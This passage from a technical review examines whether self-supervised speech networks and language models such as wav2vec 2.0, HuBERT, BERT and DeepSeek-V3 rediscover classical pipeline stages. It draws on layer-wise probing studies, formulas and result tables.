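The first measure was mutual information. For each phone in the recordings, they averaged the activations over its middle third, because the edges of a phone blend into its neighbours. They sorted these averages into 500 clusters and calculated how much knowing the cluster z reduces uncertainty about the phone y:

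I(y; z) = Σ p(y, z) × log [p(y, z) / (p(y) × p(z))], over all pairs of phone and cluster

The result is zero if the clusters are unrelated to phones, and with 39 phones it can reach about 3.6. They did the same for 500 words, using 5,000 clusters.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the second measure, compares two sets of vectors, such as a layer's activations X and the mel features Y of the same moments. It looks for weights v and w that make the two weighted sums rise and fall together as closely as possible:

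ρ₁ = max corr(vᵀX, wᵀY), over all choices of v and w

It then finds further pairs of weighted sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The final score is a weighted average of all these correlations, with a maximum of 1.

The researchers used CCA to compare layers with mel features and with GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from text that reflect meaning. These are the layers where each kind of information was strongest:

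| Information | Base model (12 transformer layers) | Large model (24 transformer layers, 60,000 hours of speech) |
|---|---|---|
| Mel features | Last convolutions and first transformer layers | Fourth convolution to transformer layer 2 |
| Phones | 6–7 | 11 and 18–19 |
| Word identity | About the same as phones | 12–18 |
| Word meaning | 7–8 | 14–16 |

The mel result is better evidence of rediscovery than the learned filters, because the convolutions in wav2vec 2.0 have no built-in squaring or smoothing. In the Large models, similarity to mel features stayed above 0.75 across the layers listed.

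Pasad and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a hierarchy from sound features through phones and word identity to word meaning. The hierarchy is clearest at its two ends. The Base model hardly separates phones from words. In the Large model, phone information peaks just before the layers richest in word information, dips in those layers, and then peaks again. A pipeline would not need to return to phones after identifying the words. The dip may also mean that phone information has spread to neighbouring time steps, where these measurements would miss it. The dip did not appear in a Large model trained on only 960 hours.

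The return to phones probably comes from the training task. The network's output has to match a hidden piece of the input, so the last layers need to turn back towards the sound. Similarity to the output of the convolutions falls through the middle of the network and rises again near the end, as in an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. (The last two layers often break this trend, but they fall into line when the network is actually filling in hidden stretches.)

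Fine-tuning the network to transcribe speech stopped its later layers from becoming more like the input again, and the top layers of the Large model gained information about word identity. This suggested that the original top layers were a poor starting point for transcription. When the researchers reset the top three layers of the Base model to random values before fine-tuning on ten minutes of speech, the word error rate fell from 49.0% to 44.1%.

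### Eleven speech networks compared

*Comparative Layer-wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) extended the comparison to eleven networks. The training objective largely determined which layers held the most phone and word information. Networks trained to recover the output of their early layers, like wav2vec 2.0, held most of it in their middle layers. Networks trained to predict clusters made from a network's intermediate layer, mainly HuBERT and WavLM, held it closer to the top. In a network with random weights, this information varied little from layer to layer, so the architecture alone does not produce these patterns.

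One network, FaST-VGS, was an exception. It started from wav2vec 2.0 and was then trained only to match speech with images, yet its later layers still became more similar to its input again. The researchers could not explain why.

*What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (Pasad, Chien and colleagues, 2023), a later study of ten networks, found that information about a word's identity is concentrated near the middle of the word. It also located word boundaries by marking the points where neighbouring activations differ most. This simple rule, which needs no training, did better than earlier, more complex methods that also worked without labels. Word segmentation, another step in the older systems, can therefore be partly recovered from the activations.

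### Does the training supply the phones?

One objection is that HuBERT's training objective may already teach it phones. HuBERT learns to predict clusters of sounds, and if those clusters resemble phones, then finding phones inside the network isn't evidence of rediscovery.

Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, provide the numbers needed to test this. The first round of training uses 100 clusters of acoustic features derived from the mel scale, so the old pipeline's first stage does help to make the targets. The group measured how much of the uncertainty about a phone disappears once the cluster is known:

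1 − H(phone | cluster) / H(phone)

The starting clusters removed about 25% of the uncertainty (entropy, H) about the phones. After one round of training, the researchers made 100 new clusters from layer 6 activations, and these removed about 57%. With 500 clusters, the figures were about 29% and 69%. The network had therefore learned much more about phones than its targets contained. Its last few layers were much worse, perhaps because they had learned to imitate the poor targets.

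A second experiment compared networks trained to predict clusters only for masked stretches of sound with networks trained to predict them only for unmasked stretches. The table gives word error rates on a difficult test set after fine-tuning on ten hours of transcribed speech.

| Training targets | Predicting hidden stretches | Labelling audible stretches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 clusters of acoustic features | 17.86% | 96.37% |
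| 500 clusters from layer 6, first round | 11.91% | 23.29% |
| 500 clusters from layer 9, second round | 10.75% | 13.79% |
| Units from a recogniser trained on transcripts | 10.38% | 9.79% |

With the crude starting clusters, learning to label audible sound was almost useless, so the targets alone can't explain what the network learned. It also had to predict missing speech from the surrounding sound. *A Comparison of Discrete Latent Variable Models for Speech Representation Learning* (2020) similarly found that units learned by predicting context distinguished phones better than units learned by reproducing the input. But as the targets improve, learning to label audible sound becomes nearly as good as predicting missing speech, or better. The objection is therefore stronger for later HuBERT models, whose targets already contain a lot of phone information, though that information came from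 an earlier HuBERT model and not from human labels.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, altered the targets directly. They used S-JEPA, a speech network that learns to predict a probability for each of 100 clusters. In one version they kept the most likely cluster's probability and shuffled the rest among the other clusters. This lowered phone accuracy by 0.12 to 1.55 percentage points in three small training runs, each on 20 hours of speech. The details of the targets therefore affect what the network learns about phones, but only modestly here. Because the most likely cluster stayed the same, the experiment doesn't show how much that cluster contributes.

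### Phones as combinations of features

Linguists describe phones by features such as voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds that separates b from p and d from t. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, tested whether speech networks represent phones in the same way. If voicing is a consistent direction in the activations, then the average activations r for these sounds should roughly satisfy

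r(b) ≈ r(p) + r(d) − r(t)

A case counted as a success if the combination was closer to real examples of b than a random other phone was, though not as close as two examples of b are to each other. On English, the best layers of HuBERT and WavLM succeeded in 94% and 92% of cases, and the best layer of wav2vec 2.0 succeeded in 61%. The same arithmetic succeeded in 19% of cases on standard acoustic features and in none on mel spectrograms.

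The researchers also tested recordings from 95 other languages, where 68% of the comparisons included a sound that English lacks. WavLM, trained only on English, still succeeded in 93% of cases, but HuBERT fell to 45% and wav2vec 2.0 to 39%. WavLM's result is stronger evidence than a match with English phones alone, because the model evidently learned features that carry over to unfamiliar sounds. However, the high scores for WavLM and HuBERT are not fully independent, because WavLM's training targets come from HuBERT.

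These findings strengthen the case that speech networks learn phonetic structure, but that structure looks less like the old phone stage. Classical recognisers treated phones as separate symbols, while WavLM represents degrees of voicing. When Choi and colleagues added more or less of the voicing direction to WavLM's activations and converted the result back to audio, the sound became more or less voiced. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations also carry information about surrounding sounds, in separate sets of directions that depend on those sounds' positions.

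In the voicing experiment, the researchers edited activations in WavLM's final layer, and a separate network turned them into sound, so the experiment did not test whether WavLM itself uses those activations.

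## The case for rediscovery in language: tagging, parsing and coreference across layers

Language pipelines had more stages than those for vision or speech, and linguists have annotated large collections of text for nearly all of these stages. Researchers can therefore look for the whole sequence inside a single network, as Tenney and colleagues did with BERT.

### The classical stages on one sentence

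On a poster about that study, the researchers annotate the sentence "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board". A classical pipeline would handle it in roughly this order:

1. Part-of-speech tagging gives each word a class. "Vinken" is a proper noun, "join" a verb and "board" a common noun.
2. Parsing works out the grammatical structure. A constituent parse groups words into nested phrases, so the noun phrase "the board" sits inside the verb phrase "will join the board". A dependency parse links pairs of words instead, with "Vinken" attached to "join" as its subject and "board" as its object.
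3. Named-entity recognition marks "Pierre Vinken" as a person.
4. Semantic role labelling works out who does what. Vinken does the joining, and the board is what he joins. These roles would stay the same in "the board will be joined by Vinken", although the grammatical subject would change.
5. Coreference resolution would connect "He" to Vinken if the next sentence began with that word.

Early mistakes in such a chain tend to spread to later stages. If the tagger mislabelled "will" as a noun, the parser would probably miss the verb phrase. Real systems were not always this strict. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) point out in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* that the pioneers of machine translation tried to carry ambiguities forward instead of settling them early, and that the strict pipeline became a common view only in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

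### Word alignment in translation

Translation systems once had a separate stage, called word alignment, that matched each word of the translation to the source words it came from. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes how older phrase-based systems built each phrase of the output from one phrase of the input. Every translation therefore came with an alignment that partly explained it.

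End-to-end translation networks have no alignment stage, but many early ones had an attention mechanism that could do something similar. Before producing output word t, the network gives every input word i a weight α_ti. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the network uses them to form a weighted sum of the input words' vectors h_i:

c_t = Σ α_ti × h_i, over all input words i

If the network puts nearly all its attention weight on the German word "Hund" when it writes "dog", the weights look just like an alignment. The network learns to assign them from the translation task alone.

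Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested how closely attention resembles word alignment in translation networks from the University of Edinburgh. They counted how often the input word with the most attention was also the one chosen by fast-align, a conventional alignment program. The two agreed on 72.5% to 78.0% of output words in five of the six language directions, but on only 14.9% from German to English. In one German sentence the attention was off by one position throughout, even though the German–English system translated well. Koehn and Knowles had no explanation for this and had seen equally large mismatches with other training data.

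Attention can do more than align words. When the network translates a verb, weight on the verb's subject and object may help it choose between possible meanings. Each input vector contains information about the rest of the sentence, so a neighbouring word's vector may sometimes serve almost as well as the corresponding word's. So although training often produces alignment-like weights, good translation doesn't require them. They are also a limited example of rediscovery, because the designers had already built in a mechanism for linking output words to input words.

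### Eight tasks on a frozen BERT

BERT has no built-in place for tags or parse trees. Tenney and colleagues studied its 12-layer and 24-layer versions, both trained on 3.3 billion words of English and then frozen.

They trained probes for eight tasks. Six correspond to the stages above, with constituents and dependencies counted separately. The other two concern the properties of each participant in an event (such as whether it acts deliberately) and the relation between two nouns (such as cause and effect). In every task, the probe receives the vectors for one or two marked stretches of text and has to choose a label. For example, given the vectors for "Pierre Vinken" and "join", it might have to label Vinken as the one who joins. Because the probe gets nothing from the rest of the sentence, any information about context has to come from BERT.

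The researchers measured where this information lies in two ways. In the first, a probe can draw on all the layers at once. It combines the vectors for word i from layers 0 to L, where layer 0 holds the word vectors before BERT has added any context:

h_i = γ × Σ s_ℓ × h_i^(ℓ), over all layers ℓ

The weights s_ℓ are positive and add up to 1, and γ adjusts the overall scale. The probe learns both during its own training, with a separate set for each task. The average layer, weighted by s_ℓ, is the task's centre of gravity:

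centre of gravity = Σ ℓ × s_ℓ

The other method, cumulative scoring, trains a series of probes. The first uses only layer 0, the next uses layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. The gain from layer ℓ is the improvement that comes from adding it:

Δ_ℓ = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ − 1

The expected layer is then the average layer weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σ (ℓ × Δ_ℓ) / Σ Δ_ℓ, over layers 1 to L

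Suppose an invented network with four layers gave these scores:

| Layers available to the probe | Tagging score | Gain | Coreference score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | | 60 | |
| 0–1 | 90 | 10 | 62 | 2 |
| 0–2 | 94 | 4 | 66 | 4 |
| 0–3 | 95 | 1 | 74 | 8 |
| 0–4 | 95 | 0 | 80 | 6 |

For tagging, the expected layer is (1×10 + 2×4 + 3×1 + 4×0) / 15 = 1.4. For coreference, it is (1×2 + 2×4 + 3×8 + 4×6) / 20 = 2.9. The network would therefore seem to resolve tagging before coreference. The calculation leaves out the examples the probe already gets right at layer 0 and those it still gets wrong at the top layer.

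An expected layer is an average, so the layers nearest to it may contribute little. A task that gained 5 points at layer 1 and 5 more at layer 4 would have an expected layer of 2.5, even though layers 2 and 3 contributed nothing.

### The order in BERT

Tenney and colleagues found the classical order with both measures. Part-of-speech tags came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Both sizes of BERT showed the same general order, with each task's information at about the same relative depth.

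Named entities fit the pipeline order less neatly. The study's abstract places them between parsing and semantic roles, but the probes could label many entities correctly after a single layer. Others needed many more layers, perhaps because labelling them required finer distinctions, such as whether a name refers to a place or an organisation.

Information about syntax was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over most of the network. For the two tasks on finer points of meaning, the probe gave nearly equal weight to every layer, and its score improved gradually until close to the top layer. Tenney and colleagues suggest that BERT may not represent these distinctions well, or that meaning may be harder to localise in general.

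The two measures also place the information at different depths. In the 24-layer BERT, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the probes put most of their weight on layers 9 to 20. The researchers attribute the early gains to easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow statistics, while harder cases take more layers. The expected layer therefore depends partly on how many easy examples a task contains.

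That share can be large, as in part-of-speech tagging. A probe got 89% of the tags right at layer 0, where the vectors contain no context. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so BERT's later layers can add little. Phones in speech recognition were similar, since the spectrogram already contained much of the information about them.

The researchers also ran the probes layer by layer on individual ambiguous sentences, using a 12-layer BERT that converts all text to lower case, so capital letters give no clue that a word is a name. One sentence, from a baseball report, began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". At first, the probes labelled "toronto" as a place. By layers 2 to 3 they had identified it as the object of "smoked", which here means "beat", and over layers 3 to 7 the entity label changed from a place to an organisation, the team.

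In the other sentence, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the television network name "china today" looks like a country followed by a date. According to the poster, the part-of-speech label for "today" changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and its entity label changed from a date to an organisation in layers 4 to 5. The probes began to label "china today" as the one doing the blacking out only in layers 6 to 9.

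A strict pipeline would settle the entity type of "toronto" before assigning its semantic role. Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT follows the classical order on average but can use higher-level information to correct earlier decisions. The sequence of labels fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody changed the semantic role to see whether the entity label would change too.

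Tenney and colleagues (2019) describe their work on BERT as exploratory and limited to one kind of network. They give the usual caution that a network may not use the information a probe decodes from it, and they warn that a probe can miss information that is present. ELMo, an older recurrent language network with only two layers above its word vectors, did not show the same order of tasks across layers. Its first recurrent layer was the most useful for every task. Niu and colleagues later reanalysed the BERT results, together with a similar study by Jawahar and colleagues (2019), and judged the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive.

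### Parse trees as distances between words

The researchers in the BERT study marked the relevant words or phrases for the probes, so the probes only had to label pieces of a parse, not find them. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether the activations contain the whole parse tree.

The explanatory post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". It contains the consecutive words "the store was out of food", but the chef is out of food, not the store. In the dependency tree, "chef" is one link away from "was", while "store" is four links away. If researchers know the number of links between every pair of words, they can rebuild the tree by joining the pairs that are one link apart.

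The structural probe looks for these distances in the activations. It multiplies every word's vector by the same matrix B, which keeps some directions and shrinks or discards others, and then measures the squared distance between the results:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

Training chooses B to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the numbers of links in trees drawn by people:

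min over B of Σ (1/n²) Σ |links(i, j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)²|

The inner sum covers all pairs of words in a sentence of n words, and the outer sum covers every sentence. Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice. This is geometrically plausible, because if each link in the tree were a step of length 1 at right angles to every other step, the squared distance between two words would equal the number of links between them, by Pythagoras's theorem.

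The researchers turn the distances back into a tree by linking all the words with the smallest possible total distance. A second matrix transforms the word vectors so that each one's squared length matches the word's depth in the tree. These depths show which word in each link is higher. The table gives the share of links placed correctly, ignoring direction, and how often the method found the tree's top word.

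| Source of the vectors | Links correct | Top word correct |
|---|---|---|
| No network: link each word to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT with 12 layers, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT with 24 layers, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The untrained layer is the most useful comparison, because it mixes information from neighbouring words without having learned any grammar. BERT's best result is almost 23 points higher than that layer's. Keeping more than about 64 to 128 dimensions in B did not help. The larger BERT has 1,024 dimensions per word, so the tree takes up a fairly small part of the space.

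Hewitt and Manning's result is stronger evidence than recovering separate labels would be, because a single transformation recovers most of the tree across many sentences. But they tested one strict hypothesis about how a network might store trees, and a more powerful probe would almost certainly parse better.

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested where structural probes fail, using the larger BERT and two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probes found grammatical links far more accurately than simple baselines did, but they tended to link words that were close together. In simple sentences with adverbs inserted between subject and verb, a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

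The probes also did poorly on deeply nested structure. For links ten levels down in the tree, they did about as well as plain distances between the untransformed activations. A word's predictability from its context made little difference to their performance, which is some evidence that they had found grammar and not just familiar word combinations.

### How a parse builds up across layers

*Derivational Probing* (2025) combines the structural probe with the expected layer to follow how a tree is built. It divides each tree into small structures, such as the links inside a subject phrase, and one large structure, the links between the main verb and the words directly attached to it. In "The concert caused a major stir", the small structures link "the" to "concert", and "a" and "major" to "stir". The large one links "concert" and "stir" to "caused".

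A network might build the small structures first (bottom-up), the large one first (top-down), or both together. To find out, the researchers trained a structural probe on a weighted mixture of layers 0 to ℓ, for every layer ℓ. They measured how many links of each kind it recovered and calculated an expected layer for each structure. They used 50,000 single-clause English sentences from Wikipedia and took the reference trees from an automatic parser.

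In both sizes of BERT, and for all four sentence patterns examined, the large structure had the highest expected layer. This fits a bottom-up order, much like that of some classical parsers, which complete each phrase before attaching it to anything larger. Part of the pattern may come from the probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes do best on words that are close together, and links inside a phrase often span fewer words than links to the main verb. But distance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because with the same method, the small and large structures appeared at about the same depth in GPT-2.

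GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector for a word contains no information from later words, while BERT uses the whole sentence at once. The researchers focused on BERT for this reason, and they note that their method can't track how GPT-2 builds a parse from one word to the next. Most large language models now also process text from left to right, so the GPT-2 result is important for judging how widely the bottom-up order holds.

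The study also compared the timing with BERT's grammatical mistakes. In sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", the verb has to agree with "senators", not the nearer "architect". The 12-layer BERT preferred the correct verb in 984 of 1,000 cases, and the 24-layer BERT in 983. When the smaller network failed, it tended to form the large structure too early, while the larger network tended to form it late. The researchers suggest that a certain range of layers is best for putting the sentence together. The evidence for this is weak, because the two networks failed only 16 and 17 times and showed opposite patterns.

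### Stages in larger language models

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, looked for stages in left-to-right models by interfering with whole layers instead of training probes. They tested GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, deleting a layer in some tests and swapping two neighbouring layers in others.

Changing the first layer ruined the predictions. The middle layers were much less sensitive, and overall the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy without further training. A classical pipeline would fail after such changes, because a parser that needs tags as input can't run before the tagger. In these networks, each layer adds its output to a running vector that passes through the whole model, so skipping one layer leaves the earlier results in place.

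From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

- The first layers combine nearby pieces of text into words and names.
- The next layers build up features of the text, while the model's provisional guess at the next word barely improves.
- From about halfway, many components together turn those features into a prediction.
- The last layers sharpen the prediction by suppressing unlikely words.

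Tagging, parsing and semantic roles would all fall within the second stage, where other studies have found a shift from syntax towards meaning. The final two stages exist because the model has to predict the next word, and they have no equivalent in a classical pipeline for analysing sentences. Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative. They note that the boundaries are fuzzy, stages can overlap, and some kinds of words may follow different routes.

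Language models receive many words in fragments, so the first stage is to reassemble them. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how Llama2-7B does this for English words. They swapped activations between paired inputs to see which components mattered, and located the process in layer 1. Attention first carries information from the earlier fragments to the last one, and the layer's feed-forward network then combines it with the last fragment's own vector. Classical systems also had to identify words before tagging them, but they did so by splitting a string of characters, whereas Llama2-7B has to rejoin words that its tokenizer split.

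*Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) reports that several model families, including Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4, process syntax in corresponding layers. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared how DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, encodes syntax and meaning. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also made paraphrases, which keep a sentence's meaning but change its wording and structure.

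They then scored how similarly the model represented the two members of each pair, from 0 for unrelated sentences to 1 for the closest match. When they kept the word vectors in order, pairs with the same grammar scored above 0.7 in every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and their score fell clearly only at the last layer. The high grammar score in the early layers probably comes partly from the words themselves, since a word's usual part of speech can be identified without context.

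To separate the two kinds of information, the researchers averaged the vectors of many sentences with the same grammatical pattern. The meanings should roughly cancel out, leaving a vector S for the pattern. They removed S from a sentence vector X by subtracting the part of X that points in the same direction:

X − (X·S / |S|²) × S

For meaning, they did the same with the average of a sentence's translations into six languages. The table shows how well two probes then worked at the best layer in each case.

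| Removed from the sentence vector | Identifying the grammatical pattern | Finding the paraphrase among the top three matches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| The sentence's own grammatical average | 10% | 90% |
| A random grammatical average | 81% | 85% |
| The sentence's own meaning average | 85% | 66% |
| A random meaning average | 85% | 83% |

On this test, DeepSeek-V3 stores grammar and meaning in largely separate directions. The similarity scores separated them less cleanly, because removing the grammatical average also made paraphrases less similar, especially in the central layers. Acevedo and colleagues see their results as partly confirming the classical order. Meaning becomes prominent later than syntax, but syntax remains readable throughout, so the model has no point where one stage ends and the next begins.

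The same order appeared in another model, Pythia-6.9B. Its grammatical averages accounted for up to about half of the sentence vectors' squared length very early in training, while the share for meaning grew later. The researchers used sentences of at most ten words and did not intervene during text generation. In DeepSeek-V3's central layers, the averages for grammar and meaning together accounted for no more than about 40% of the squared length.

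Models can also fail grammatical tests when the grammar is readable from their internal states. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found that syntax probing results did not predict how well 32 models did on such tests. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) studied sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one leaving, although Mary is nearer to the verb. A linear probe on Qwen3-14B identified the right person every time, but the model chose the correct paraphrase in only 58% of cases. The study had only 24 sentences of this kind, in three languages, and the probe's score was the best from many layers and settings, so the true gap may well be smaller.

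## The view that the information is present but not arranged as a pipeline

Tenney and colleagues summarized each task by an average layer, but very different networks could produce the same averages. Suppose BERT processed word forms, grammar and meaning in parallel from the first layer to the last. If most of the information about tags appeared in the early layers, while information about meaning built up slowly, the average layer for meaning would be deeper even though processing of both had started at the same time.

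Niu and colleagues propose that surface, syntactic and semantic information run through BERT's layers in parallel "stripes" rather than in a pipeline, with semantic information spread most evenly. They accept that BERT's activations contain real linguistic structure and dispute only how it is arranged.

### Why an average layer can mislead

Niu and colleagues ranked the eight tasks in pipeline order, from part-of-speech tagging to the two tasks on finer points of meaning, and calculated how closely three measures followed that ranking. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and −1 is a perfect match in reverse. The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the measure and the ranking were unrelated.

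| Measure | Correlation with pipeline order | p |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity | 0.319 | 0.44 |
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| Concentration of the gains | −0.869 | 0.005 |

The third measure ignores where the gains fall and asks only how unevenly they are distributed. If p_ℓ is the share of a task's gains that comes from layer ℓ, and L is the number of layers, then

concentration = Σ p_ℓ × log(p_ℓ × L), over all layers ℓ

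This measure is zero when every layer contributes equally and highest when one layer contributes everything. Tasks late in the pipeline had gains spread most evenly across layers, and this pattern was almost as strong as the one for the expected layer.

The two patterns are hard to separate, because spreading out the gains moves the average towards the middle of the network. Take three invented tasks in a 24-layer network. Each gets a certain share of its gains from layer 1, and the rest comes equally from all 24 layers:

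| Extra share from layer 1 | Layer with the largest gain | Expected layer | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 2.2 | 2.56 |
| 60% | 1 | 5.6 | 1.31 |
| 30% | 1 | 9.1 | 0.44 |

Every task in this example starts at layer 1 and gains most there, even though the expected layers look like three successive stages. BERT's results are partly similar. All eight tasks had their largest gain in the first four layers, and six had it in the first.

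Niu and colleagues also object to using layer numbers as quantities. Layer 20 comes after layer 10 but does not necessarily represent twice as much processing. In the expected layer, a gain of 1 point at layer 20 counts as much as a gain of 10 points at layer 2, so they compare the measure to torque, where a small weight far from a lever's pivot balances a large one close to it.

They therefore tried a version that uses only the order of the layers. For each task, they ranked the layers by gain and measured how consistently the gains shrank with depth. The gains shrank most consistently for part-of-speech tags (0.659) and least for relations between nouns (0.261), as expected of a pipeline. But coreference (0.428) scored slightly higher than constituents (0.413), which would place it earlier. The correlation with pipeline order was −0.793, weaker than the correlation for concentration.

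With only eight tasks, differences between correlations of this size mean little, and two of those tasks have no settled place in a classical pipeline. Niu and colleagues say the evidence fits parallel stripes as well as it fits a pipeline. They had to work partly from unlabelled bar charts because the original study did not print the gains for each layer. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in these networks, recommends that researchers report complete data.

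*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) identifies a separate weakness in the centre of gravity. If one layer's vectors are a tenth as long as another's, a probe that mixes layers has to give that layer ten times the weight for the two to contribute equally. In XLNet, a relative of BERT, the word vectors at layer 0 are far shorter than those in the layers above. An earlier study found that a coreference probe put a large weight on layer 0 and concluded that XLNet relied heavily on it, but the weight may only have compensated for the short vectors. BERT's vectors vary much less in length, though Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even small differences could affect the result.

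They scored each layer separately instead, by how much a probe on that layer helped to compress the correct labels. Compared with BERT, linguistic information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet and in later layers in a third network, ELECTRA. They suggest the training task explains this. BERT and XLNet have to recover words at the end, while ELECTRA has to spot words that another network has replaced, which may depend more on context.

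*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that the neurons most closely tied to a linguistic property are spread over all of BERT's layers, but come from fewer layers in the other models studied. The idea that properties are encoded side by side across the layers, rather than in successive stages, may therefore fit BERT better than some related models.

### Ten sentence-level tasks

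The other well-known evidence for a pipeline in BERT comes from Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* They used the 12-layer network and took one vector per layer for each sentence, from the marker that BERT places at the start of its input. They trained a separate probe on each layer for ten tasks:

| What the probe predicts | Kind of task | Best layer | Accuracy at best layer | Accuracy at layer 12 |
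|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 3 | 96.2% | 69.5% |
| Which words occur | Surface | 4 | 69.8% | 49.1% |
| Depth of the parse tree | Syntactic | 6 | 41.3% | 34.7% |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | Syntactic | 7 | 84.1% | 76.5% |
| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | Syntactic | 9 | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| Tense | Semantic | 9 | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| Singular or plural subject | Semantic | 6 | 88.1% | 84.0% |
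| Singular or plural object | Semantic | 7 | 82.2% | 78.7% |
| Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | Semantic | 12 | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | Semantic | 9 | 78.7% | 74.9% |

In Jawahar and colleagues' tests of BERT, performance on all the syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peaks at layers 6 to 9. They nevertheless concluded that surface information is at the bottom of the network, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top.

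Niu and colleagues tested the claim with Kendall's τ, which measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 if they have the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. τ between each task's best layer and its place in the sequence from surface to syntax to meaning was 0.596, but it fell to 0.269 without the two surface tasks. They also gave every task a different layer, choosing the assignment with the best combined accuracy, and τ fell from 0.455 to 0.049 when they left out the surface tasks. So the surface tasks are separate from the rest in the table, but there is little order between syntax and meaning.

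The best layer can also depend on tiny differences in accuracy. Accuracy on tense stays between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to layer 12, so placing tense at layer 9 means very little.

Even the result for surface features partly reflects information that BERT loses in training. Jawahar and colleagues ran the same probes on an untrained BERT, and at layer 12 it scored 21.4 points higher than the trained one on sentence length. They suggest that BERT learns more complex information at the expense of such simple features.

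One criticism of the labels helps the pipeline view. A reviewer of Niu and colleagues' paper questioned whether tense, subject number and object number are semantic, and Niu and colleagues agreed that they are arguably grammatical. If those three tasks count as syntax, the two remaining semantic tasks peak at layers 9 and 12, while the syntactic ones still peak at layers 6 to 9. Two tasks are too few to establish an order, but the low correlations depend partly on a doubtful classification.

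In a further test, Jawahar and colleagues used a probe to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural in sentences with different numbers of misleading nouns between subject and verb. With no misleading nouns, every layer scored between 90% and 96%. With four, layer 1 scored 20%, and the best layer, the ninth, scored 49%, about as well as guessing. Depth evidently helps with harder cases of a single grammatical task, so a task's average layer will depend on how many hard cases its test set contains.

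In the other test, they tried to reconstruct BERT's sentence vectors from word vectors combined with information about each word's position. From layer 5 upwards, using positions in a parse tree gave a closer match than using word order or positions in a random tree. This is good evidence that BERT represents tree structure, but that structure appears across two-thirds of the network rather than in a single parsing stage.

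### GridLoc: probing by layer and by word

Niu and colleagues also built a probe of their own, GridLoc, to find out how much averages over sentences conceal. Tenney and colleagues' probe used the same layer weights for every sentence, but GridLoc calculates new ones each time, in two steps. Within each layer ℓ, a small recurrent network gives every word or word fragment i a weight a_iℓ, and the probe combines their vectors:

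v_ℓ = Σ a_iℓ × h_i^(ℓ), over all words i

It then gives each layer a weight b_ℓ and combines the layers:

v = Σ b_ℓ × v_ℓ, over all layers ℓ

The weights in each sum are positive and add up to 1. A classifier uses v to predict the answer, and the researchers read the weights to see which words and layers the probe relied on.

They used the same ten tasks and version of BERT as Jawahar and colleagues. They trained the probe from 20 random starting points and recorded its weights after each of 30 passes through the training data, which gave 600 results per task. Kendall's τ between the top layer and the surface–syntax–meaning sequence was 0.503 across all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. This agrees with their reanalysis of the older data.

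The layer weights also varied from sentence to sentence. In the task of spotting swapped words, the standard deviation of the top layer was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another. In one run on a different task, the average weights did not settle until about the fifteenth pass. Some of the apparent arrangement in BERT may therefore come from the probe's training.

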